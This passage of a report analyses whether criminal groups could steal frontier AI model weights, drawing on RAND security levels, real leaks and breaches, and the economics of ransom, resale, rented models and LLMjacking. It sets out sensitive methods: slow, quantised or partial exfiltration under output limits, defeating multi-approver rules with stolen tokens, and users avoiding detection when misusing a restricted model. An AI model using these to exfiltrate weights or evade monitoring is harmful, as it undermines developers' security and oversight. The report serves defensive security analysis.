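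Australian police estimate the worldwide clean-up costs of TeamPCP's attacks at hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Help Net Security. Even $200 million spread across 1,000 organisations would average $200,000 each, eight times the price of the Mistral files. The average could be lower because police count more than 1,000 victims, and a few large companies probably bore much of the cost.

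## Whether criminal groups could reach frontier model weights

The files that TeamPCP offered from Mistral were too small to contain a large model's weights. Other models' weights have leaked, though not always through a break-in. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

### Models that have already leaked

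NovelAI, a subscription service that generates stories and images, launched its image generator on 3 October 2022 and suffered a data breach three days later. The following month its owner, Anlatan (2022), asked GitHub to remove a repository with links to the leaked software. The company said this was the second time it had caught the same user distributing its "model and development code", and it listed 23 copies of the repository made by other users. Anlatan did not say in the request who had broken in or how.

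The image model was a modified version of Stable Diffusion, which anyone could already download. The thief therefore got Anlatan's improvements, which cost far less to produce than a frontier model. Anlatan later published the weights of its oldest anime model for research and personal use (NovelAI).

Meta's language model LLaMA leaked in March 2023 without any break-in. Meta had given the weights to researchers it approved case by case, and within weeks someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. Meta said some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process". Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model.

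In January 2024 a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model on the sharing site Hugging Face. Some testers ranked it close to GPT-4, then the leading model. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was an old Mistral model and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer (VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*). The copy carried a watermark, which may have helped Mistral trace it. Mensch did not demand its removal, but suggested the poster consider crediting Mistral.

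Meta and Mistral lost control of model weights after giving copies to outsiders. These leaks show how quickly weights spread once one holder shares them, but they are little help in judging whether criminals could take weights that a developer keeps to itself.

An intruder broke into OpenAI's systems in early 2023. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that the intruder copied details from an internal forum where employees discussed the company's technology, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and kept its models. OpenAI's executives believed the intruder was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

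Neither the companies nor the attackers reported that a frontier model's weights were stolen in the 2025 and 2026 thefts from Google, OpenAI and Mistral described earlier. Weights could still have been stolen from these companies or others, since a developer might not notice a theft or might decide not to disclose it.

OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms and Major Source Code* (2026) reports two other kinds of loss at Anthropic. A packaging error exposed 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic also accused Chinese firms of using large networks of accounts to extract capabilities from its Claude model. A company can extract capabilities by collecting a model's answers and training its own model to imitate them, without obtaining the weights.

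### From an employee's account to a copy of the weights

An attacker who takes over an employee's account can usually do whatever that employee can do. The attacker's access to the weights therefore depends on how the developer lets its staff use them. At SL2, the level below the one meant to stop crime syndicates, RAND accepts that researchers may copy the weights to another server for their work if they protect the copy as well. An attacker using one of these researchers' accounts might be able to make a copy too.

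At SL3 the developer keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, and even authorised staff can't read them directly. RAND suggests three ways for staff to work with them:

- Approved functions: a researcher sends an input to the model and gets back its output, through software that the security team has checked.
- Limited output: a researcher can run any code on the weights, but the system lets only a small amount of data out.
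- An isolated network: a researcher has full access on computers with no outside connections, in a room where nobody may bring in or take out storage devices.

The security team has to check approved functions carefully. RAND gives the example of a function that returns a single weight. It looks harmless, but someone could run it repeatedly until they had the whole model.

RAND would limit the second method to 100 people and the third to 50. It would let only 20 people copy the weights and would require several people, including a senior executive, to approve each full copy. It would also require at least two people to approve any change to sensitive code, and security staff to review sensitive actions in advance.

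These rules would make help-desk impersonation much less useful. A caller who took over an ordinary researcher's account would get only a restricted interface. To copy the weights, the caller would need the account of one of 20 people and would have to deceive or impersonate the people who approve copies. SL2 already requires hardware keys for sensitive actions, so a fake login page would not be enough.

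RAND warns that requiring a second approval offers no protection if someone can force a change through or open the files directly. Automated systems need the same restrictions as staff, because an attack like the one on TanStack's release system could succeed at an AI developer if one of its automated systems had unrestricted access to the weights.

The experts RAND consulted disagreed about which measures are most effective. For the attacks in this report, storing the weights centrally and banning direct reading of them probably matter most, because these measures still limit an attacker who has a working login. They would lose much of their benefit if a forgotten copy of the weights remained on a less secure server.

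Several other SL3 measures address the methods that extortion crews have used:

| Method | SL3 measure |
|---|---|
| Malicious packages, as at LiteLLM | Code that touches the weights uses as little outside software as possible, all of it well established |
| Break-ins at suppliers | Suppliers' security matches the developer's own, and no outside service has access to the weights |
| Known software flaws | Employees' devices get critical fixes within two days, and production systems within seven |
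| Bribed employees | A programme to detect insider threats, and monitoring of all work with the weights |
| Intruders who have got past one defence | A second, independent layer of security, and decoys that reveal an intruder |

The restrictions hinder research. RAND notes that many existing tools for debugging models and studying how they work need full access to the weights, so they wouldn't meet SL3. Some of its experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless a developer cuts the number of people with access, for example to the low tens. Others thought this was unnecessary or unworkable.

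### How long it takes to copy a terabyte

RAND also expects the size of frontier models to make theft easier to notice and prevent. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fill one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying them takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second, or about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit a second.

The size of model weights is a weak barrier to theft if a company doesn't limit outgoing data. GitHub detected its intruders the same day, but a thief with a fast connection could have copied a terabyte in that time. Criminals have also carried out large thefts before, such as the 630 gigabytes that World Leaks published.

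A strict limit on outbound data would make the weights take far longer to steal over a network. As an example, RAND suggests letting no more than 400 kilobytes an hour leave the server that holds them. It equates this with about 100 bits a second, but the correct figure is about 890. Even at the higher rate, a terabyte would take 285 years to copy out.

A thief can shorten the transfer by taking less data. Rounding each parameter to four bits would halve the size of this model, and models often still work reasonably well after such rounding. Many large models consist of separate "experts", only some of which process any given input. RAND thinks that even a quarter of such a model's weights might provide dangerous capabilities.

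| What the thief copies | Size | At 100 megabits a second | At 1 gigabit a second | At 400 kilobytes an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the weights | 1 TB | 22 hours | 2.2 hours | 285 years |
| All the weights, rounded to four bits | 500 GB | 11 hours | 1.1 hours | 143 years |
| A quarter of the rounded weights | 125 GB | 2.8 hours | 17 minutes | 36 years |

The last row assumes that both shortcuts work together, which may not be true of a particular model. RAND advises developers to assume that a thief needs a tenth of the stored size or less. The limit would still hold in this example, but it would be much less useful for a small model with dangerous capabilities.

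A thief who spread the terabyte over 90 days would need to send only about 1 megabit a second, which could pass for ordinary traffic. An alarm that looks for sudden jumps might miss it, but a fixed limit on the total data sent would stop it. The thief would also have to stay hidden for three months, but the intruder at Salesloft apparently went unnoticed for months too.

Accounts need a shared output limit as well as individual ones. RAND also suggests giving each approved researcher 1 gigabyte of output a month, with perhaps 50 such accounts. Together they could take out 600 gigabytes a year, or 60% of the model in this example, far above the 1% a year that RAND gives elsewhere as a sensible total. A thief would need to control all 50 accounts to take the full amount.

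A developer also can't put such a low limit on its public service, which has to send text to many customers at once. The developer has to restrict what that service's software can return and watch for output that doesn't look like normal text. RAND describes a heated debate among its experts. Some considered limits on output extremely useful, and others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. RAND reserves limits enforced by hardware for SL4, so a developer at SL3 may rely on software limits, which an intruder with administrator rights might be able to switch off.

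### What developers say they can stop

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had strengthened its security mainly against sophisticated non-state attackers. Under its policy at the time, these protections were meant to stop attackers including organised criminals, but not "sophisticated insiders", a narrower goal than SL3, which also covers insiders. Anthropic also said that two people had to authorise access to the weights and that it had introduced early limits on outgoing data.

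Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework used RAND's levels to recommend security roughly equal to SL2 for models that could give substantial help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, and SL3 or SL4 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research. A model with only the first kind of capability could therefore meet the recommendation without protection against insiders or a syndicate's targeted attack. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 listed types of safeguards for its more dangerous models, such as strict access control, but didn't tie them to a level of attacker.

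Developers revise these policies often, and the 2025 versions may not describe their protections at the end of 2026. A policy also shows what a company intends to stop, which may differ from what it can stop. At SL3, RAND calls for a well-funded, elite outside team with access to the system's design and code to try to break in and to test what an insider could do. If a developer published the results, outsiders would have much better evidence of what it can stop than its policy provides.

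### How a theft might succeed

Criminals might begin by recruiting an insider. Lapsus$ openly tried to do this, and a group that expected a large ransom could offer an AI researcher a lot of money. Members of the Com have also threatened executives' families, and could put similar pressure on an engineer. Requiring several people to approve access makes one corrupt employee less dangerous, but that employee could still tell outsiders where copies of the weights are kept and how the monitoring works.

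Contractors and cloud hosts give criminals more possible ways in. Many developers rent computers from cloud companies, whose administrators may have extensive control over those machines. RAND therefore recommends that developers keep weights on machines they don't share with other organisations. Even well-funded technology companies can make simple storage mistakes. In 2023 Microsoft's AI researchers accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, according to a headline that RAND cites.

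Criminals can also buy flaws they can't find themselves. RAND uses an illustrative price of $500,000 for a flaw that lets an attacker run code through the Chrome browser. That price would be half the largest budget RAND describes for crime syndicates, but CL0P has paid for zero-days before and made a profit.

A cheaper flaw can sometimes be enough. The attackers who broke into LastPass, which stores its customers' passwords, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. RAND recounts that the software's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier. The attackers then reached a corporate vault. LastPass had strong reason to guard that vault closely, so the case is a warning to companies that trust their most important secret to a few carefully chosen employees.

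### Why most groups would probably fail

The extortion crews in this report mostly took data that a compromised account or token could access, such as customer records, support tickets and source code. To steal well-protected weights, a group would have to find them, get past the restricted interface, obtain or avoid approvals, and move a very large file without setting off an alarm. It would have to succeed at every step at the same company, whereas the Snowflake and Salesforce thieves could move on to another victim whenever an attempt failed.

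The groups also seem poorly suited to patient work. Lapsus$ revealed its own theft from Microsoft, and TeamPCP was in a hurry to sell. A quieter group might do better, and outsiders would be less likely to hear about it, so the public cases probably make criminals as a whole look more careless than they are.

A capable group could plausibly steal weights from a developer that lets researchers keep their own copies and doesn't limit outgoing data. It would probably need an insider's help and unusual patience to steal them from a developer that really meets SL3. It is hard to say how many developers do, because they have good reason to keep the most useful details of their defences secret.

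### Why training methods are harder to guard

A developer can keep its weights in a few places and monitor the data that leaves them, but it can't do the same with what its researchers know about training a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, examines how to protect "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better. This knowledge is spread across code, documents, messages, experiments and people's memories, and someone can pass on an important part of it in a few lines of code or a short conversation.

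Limits on outgoing data do almost nothing to stop the theft of notes. A page of notes is about 3 kilobytes, so it could be sent out in less than 30 seconds under the 400-kilobyte limit. The thief also doesn't need access to the systems that hold the weights. The intruder in OpenAI's forum, for example, never reached the company's models. Code repositories carry the same risk, so the names of Mistral's stolen repositories matter.

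Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 attack methods and propose five security levels for insights, matched to the five levels of attacker in the earlier report. Their main recommendation is to divide up the knowledge. A researcher working on one part of the training process would see only the documents and code for that part, and few people or systems would hold a complete method. An attacker who took over one account would then learn less.

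The first two levels mostly extend ordinary company security. The third, which corresponds to criminal groups and insiders, adds formal classification of secrets, separate sections of the network, and checks on suppliers and on the risk from employees. These measures could slow research, because people often improve a method by learning what colleagues have tried. Under the framework, each developer decides which insights are important enough to justify slower research.

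A stolen method is less immediately useful than stolen weights, because the thief or a buyer still needs data, computers and skilled staff to train a model with it. But the developer has no remedy once a competitor learns the technique, whereas it can replace a stolen password.

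## Whether stolen model weights would pay

A criminal group that stole a frontier model's weights could demand a ransom from the developer, sell the weights to a rival or a state, charge other criminals to use the model, or use it in its own attacks. The income would have to cover the cost of the theft, including failed attempts. RAND puts a crime syndicate's budget for an operation at up to $1 million. If a group spent that much on each attempt and one in ten succeeded, each successful theft would have to bring in $10 million for the group to break even. A group with a cooperative insider might need far less.

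### A ransom from the developer

The developer has the most obvious reason to pay, because it can't recall weights once someone has published them. It has already spent the training money, but a leak would cost it future income from customers who could get the same model elsewhere. If the model had dangerous abilities, the developer might also be held responsible for what other people did with the copy.

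It makes sense for a developer to pay at most the loss from a leak multiplied by how much paying lowers the chance of one. If a leak would cost the developer $200 million and paying would cut the chance from 90% to 60%, the payment would be worth up to $60 million. It would be worth nothing if the thieves were just as likely to leak the weights after taking the money.

The developer would have no proof that the thieves had deleted the weights, the same problem that victims of LockBit and ShinyHunters faced. Weights lose value as newer models appear, so the developer might pay to delay a leak until it had a successor ready. But the thieves could demand a second payment while the model was still valuable.

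Few victims pay to keep stolen data from being published; among Coveware's clients, 15% do. At that rate, a group that spent $1 million per attempt and stole the weights in one attempt out of ten would need ransoms of about $67 million to break even, close to the $70 million that LockBit demanded from TSMC, apparently without success. If half the attempts succeeded, the group would need about $13 million, more than twice the median payment by the largest companies in Sophos's survey. A developer might be more likely to pay for its weights than an average victim is for its customer list, which would lower both break-even figures.

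Paying could also be illegal. US sanctions forbid payments to people and groups on the Treasury's list, and the Treasury can fine a company that didn't know whom it was paying. Because criminal groups change names and share members, a developer could rarely be sure that it wasn't paying someone on the list.

Criminals have already held less prominent AI models to ransom. In the second quarter of 2026, Mandiant worked on several extortion cases in which attackers had taken proprietary models, source code and prompts, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). One group threatened to publish a healthcare organisation's model and drug research unless the organisation paid. ITmedia's *サイバー攻撃者はAIを使うだけではない 企業のAI資産自体を狙い始めている* describes another victim, a company that generates media with AI, from which attackers took source code, prompts and model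 scripts. Neither report says whether the victims paid. The healthcare model was probably much smaller and easier to reach than a frontier model, and the drug research may have been worth more to the thieves than the model.

Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) said in March that the most pressing challenges were rarely AI-specific attacks such as model theft. The later cases are compatible with that view, since the thieves seem to have taken the models along with whatever else they could reach.

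### A sale to a rival or a state

Weights should fetch more than the $25,000 to $95,000 that TeamPCP asked for stolen code, because a buyer with the right hardware could use them almost immediately. But the seller would have to prove that they were genuine. The buyer could question the model and compare its answers with those of the developer's own service, but a fraudster could pass that test by secretly forwarding the questions to the real service. A small sample of the weights shows little about the rest, and a buyer who has received the whole file no longer needs to pay for it. A go-between could hold the money while the buyer ran tests, but both sides would have to trust the go-between not to keep a copy.

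A rival can also get part of what it wants without buying stolen weights, by imitating a model's answers, as Anthropic accused Chinese firms of doing. Google regards this method, called distillation, as theft of intellectual property. ITmedia reports that one campaign against Google's models used more than 100 million prompts, which would cost more than $1 million at an assumed one cent each. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reports that the attempts Google blocked in 2025 came from private companies and researchers. It quotes Jamie Collier, an adviser at Google Threat Intelligence Group, calling the trend "industrial-scale extraction of the models themselves". Distillation rarely reproduces everything the original can do, so a rival might still pay for the weights, but the cheaper alternative limits how much it would pay.

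A state buyer would have fewer legal worries and could pay more. But the states with the strongest hackers could also try to steal the weights, and their spies can meet some of their needs with open-weight models, which anyone can download for free. SiliconANGLE reports that Google suspects an alleged China-linked group of running such models inside cloud systems the group had broken into, which would have kept its prompts away from the monitoring on commercial services.

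Selling to a state would also expose the thieves to heavier penalties and more determined investigators. In US law, stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government carries up to 15 years in prison, compared with 10 for ordinary trade secret theft. Police can also move quickly when a theft concerns a government. Jordan announced the arrest of a suspected ShinyHunters member 11 days after the group claimed to have the FBI's files. The nearest thing to a precedent for such a sale is an uncorroborated claim by the group using the Lapsus$ name that Chinese companies had bought Mercor's data.

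### Renting out the stolen model

A group could keep the weights and charge other criminals to use the model. Its customers would get a service that the developer couldn't monitor or switch off, and the group could retrain the model to refuse fewer requests.

The main running cost would be hardware. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory. A trillion-parameter model that fills 1 terabyte would fit on 13 of them, and 16 would leave 280 gigabytes for users' conversations. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, renting 16 for 30 days would cost 16 × $3 × 24 × 30 = $34,560. Actual prices depend on the chip, the contract and demand. Newer chips with more memory would reduce the number needed but usually cost more each. Rounding the weights to four bits would let the model fit on eight H100s and halve the bill, though it might reduce the model's quality.

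Underground prices for AI access give an idea of what customers would pay. Jet Night, which resells stolen access, charges about $60 a month for unlimited use, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026). Techzine reports discounts of 40–60% at a marketplace called silver.inc. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), relaying a Financial Times report, mentions discounts of up to 97%. The table applies these discounts to a $200 subscription.

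| Monthly price | Basis | Subscribers needed at $3 per chip-hour | Subscribers needed at $6 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | Full price | 173 | 346 |
| $100 | Half price, the middle of silver.inc's range | 346 | 692 |
| $60 | Jet Night's price | 576 | 1,152 |
| $6 | 97% discount | 5,760 | 11,520 |

An underground service could plausibly have a few hundred subscribers. Sixteen chips could probably serve them if they mostly held ordinary conversations. If a tenth of Jet Night's 576 break-even customers were active at once, each active customer would have nearly 5 gigabytes of memory. Customers who ran automated attacks around the clock would soon crowd out the others.

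But these numbers cover only the cost of hosting. With 1,000 subscribers at $60, the group would have $25,440 a month left over and would need more than three years to recover $1 million spent on the theft. The model would be out of date long before then. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that freely available models were about four months behind the leading ones. To recover the $1 million in four months, the group would need about 4,700 subscribers, probably more than 16 chips could serve. The stolen model might keep its advantage for longer in some skills, such as finding security flaws.

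The group could cut its costs by running the model on someone else's machines. In April 2026, an attacker used an exposed GitHub access token to start powerful GPU servers at a victim's expense, SiliconANGLE reports. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* describes what appears to be the same case, in which the attacker also asked the cloud provider to raise the victim's GPU limit. Sixteen GPUs at $3 an hour each would add $1,152 a day to the victim's bill, which a large company might overlook for weeks. However, anyone who investigated would find a copy of the stolen model, and the developer would learn of a theft it might not have noticed.

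Criminals who sell AI services have so far found it easier to use other companies' models. Xanthorox, an AI service aimed at criminals, relied on commercial models, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026).

### The easier trade in stolen access

Jet Night's business depends on LLMjacking, in which a criminal steals a cloud login or an API key and uses it to run AI models at the victim's expense. The security company Sysdig coined the term in 2024. Google and Mandiant reported in November 2026 that some victims had been charged more than $100,000 in a day, and that bills had reached $1 million before the criminals lost access.

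Like ransomware crews, these criminals divide the work. Some break into companies' cloud accounts, while others run "LLM Mixers", which pool stolen keys and sell access to subscribers. Keys that one supplier provided to Jet Night left a company with nearly $1 million in charges. In several cases, the intruders switched on AI services that the victim hadn't been using.

Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* (2026) quotes Collier comparing the trade to the earlier practice of mining cryptocurrency on hacked cloud accounts. He said Google had seen only a few cases at the start of the year and now saw a whole ecosystem. Other evidence points the same way:

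- Between December 2025 and January 2026, decoy systems recorded 35,000 attack sessions against exposed AI infrastructure, as Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, reported.
- The average underground price of AI accounts more than doubled in 2026, according to ITmedia.
- Attackers built an AI agent that takes over exposed models and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency, according to Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*.

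Google sells cloud security, and Cohen and Fogel's employer, Pillar Security, sells protection for AI systems, so both companies benefit from alarm about this trade. An attack session on a decoy also isn't a successful theft. The rise in prices is better evidence of demand, because the number of sellers also grew sharply, according to ITmedia, and that would normally push prices down.

The rise in demand could make stolen weights more valuable, but stolen access undercuts them. A Mixer pays for neither training nor chips, and its customers can switch to a new model on the day it comes out. However, stolen access can be unreliable. Jet Night has announced several outages, probably because victims discovered the break-ins and cancelled their keys, and some sellers promise a free replacement if a provider blocks an account. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) lists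 spending caps and limits on each model among the recommended defences. If most companies adopted these, stolen access would become scarcer and a privately hosted model more attractive.

### The October 2026 attack on LiteLLM

LiteLLM, the AI library that TeamPCP had tampered with in March, suffered a second attack in October. It began on 27 May, when LiteLLM accidentally published a configuration file containing the master key to a tool it used to run AI agents. The company noticed and removed the file but never cancelled the key, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026).

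On 10 October someone used the key to enter the tool and took a GitHub token that gave control of all LiteLLM's repositories. The attacker then stole two engineers' tokens. A release normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, but that month LiteLLM had relaxed the rule to speed up releases, letting any two engineers start and approve one. The attacker used one engineer's token to start a release and the other's to approve it. A rule that several people must approve each copy of a model's weights would fail in the same way if one intruder controlled all the approvers' accounts.

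The malicious version appeared on PyPI at 11:39 UTC on 21 October. An outside researcher reported it within half an hour, but PyPI didn't block it until 13:23. The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reported that the malware collected cloud logins and looked for the login files of AI coding tools, including Codex, Claude, Gemini and Cursor.

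About four and a half hours after the upload, the attacker was trying stolen logins for Amazon's cloud service to see which AI models each account could use. Wiz said this matched the pattern of LLMjacking. The tests don't show whether anyone used or sold the access. By 26 October no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach. LiteLLM at first suspected a software flaw, and later said that parts of its early account were inaccurate or incomplete.

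The attacker had apparently used a forgotten key to get usable AI accounts in 11 days. A thief who wanted model weights would have to get through much stronger defences and then pay for computing power to run the model.

### Using the model in attacks

Weights would be most valuable to a group that needed abilities it couldn't get from a public model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 40 companies access to Claude Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because of its skill at finding security flaws. Anthropic used it to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

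Here the money would come from the victims of later attacks. Selling a single flaw in the Chrome browser at RAND's illustrative price of $500,000 would cover more than 14 months of hosting in the example above, and CL0P earned far more than that from the flaws it exploited. A group with skills like CL0P's could therefore earn far more by using a stolen model than by renting it out. It would need people who could turn flaws into working attacks, and it would have to act quickly because defenders with access to the same model would be finding and fixing many of the same flaws, as Mozilla did.

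Outsiders used Mythos without stealing its weights. Bloomberg reported that members of a private Discord chat, one of whom worked as a contractor for Anthropic, got in on the day Anthropic announced the model. They reportedly guessed its online location using information from the Mercor breach about how Anthropic had named or located earlier models. If so, files stolen from Mercor helped outsiders reach the most restricted product of one of its customers. A source also told Bloomberg that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems and had no sign that the intrusion went further.

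David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak was "bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. He also said China must already have got in, but his only evidence was how easily this group had done so. If he is right about how many people had access, criminals who want a restricted model would probably find it much easier to bribe or impersonate an authorised user than to steal the weights.

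However, criminals with that kind of access risk being noticed if they use it for hacking. The Discord group avoided questions about hacking so that Anthropic wouldn't notice, and asked Mythos only for harmless things such as simple websites, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. A group with its own copy could ask anything, which is probably the best reason to steal weights if it wants to find flaws on a large scale.

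It is less clear how much stolen weights would add to the tools such a group already has. Lindner himself was unsure how much of Mythos's danger was real and how much was marketing. SiliconANGLE describes a suspected criminal who combined an AI coding chatbot with prepared instructions and collected thousands of credentials in under six hours. In May, Google had reported the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to build a working zero-day exploit. Neither account mentions stolen weights. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, expects criminals to favour attacks that move faster than defenders can respond. He told Sugue that stolen access could bring "a deluge of cheap, autonomous attacks". On his view, criminals can become much more dangerous without having a frontier model's weights.

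### Publishing weights for fame

All these calculations assume that the thieves want money. A crew that wants attention could publish the weights online, as Lapsus$ did with some victims' data. This costs almost nothing and needs no buyer. Few leaks would impress other members of the Com more than the leak of a famous company's best model.

Extortionists can sometimes make money from publicity too. In August 2026 someone leaked material from *Grand Theft Auto VI* every day for a week, alongside a manifesto and a memecoin, a cryptocurrency whose price depends mostly on publicity. Researchers recognised a familiar extortion method with an unusually large audience, according to *The GTA VI leaks are breaking the internet* (Kapko, 2026). A crew with a stolen AI model could try the same thing and earn something even if the developer refused to pay.

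Few of the crew's followers could run a terabyte-sized model, but companies and criminal services with enough chips could, and people would quickly make smaller versions. The crew would lose its bargaining power as soon as it published the weights, so a crew that wanted both money and fame would probably look for a buyer first and publish only if it found none, as TeamPCP threatened to do with the code from Mistral and GitHub.
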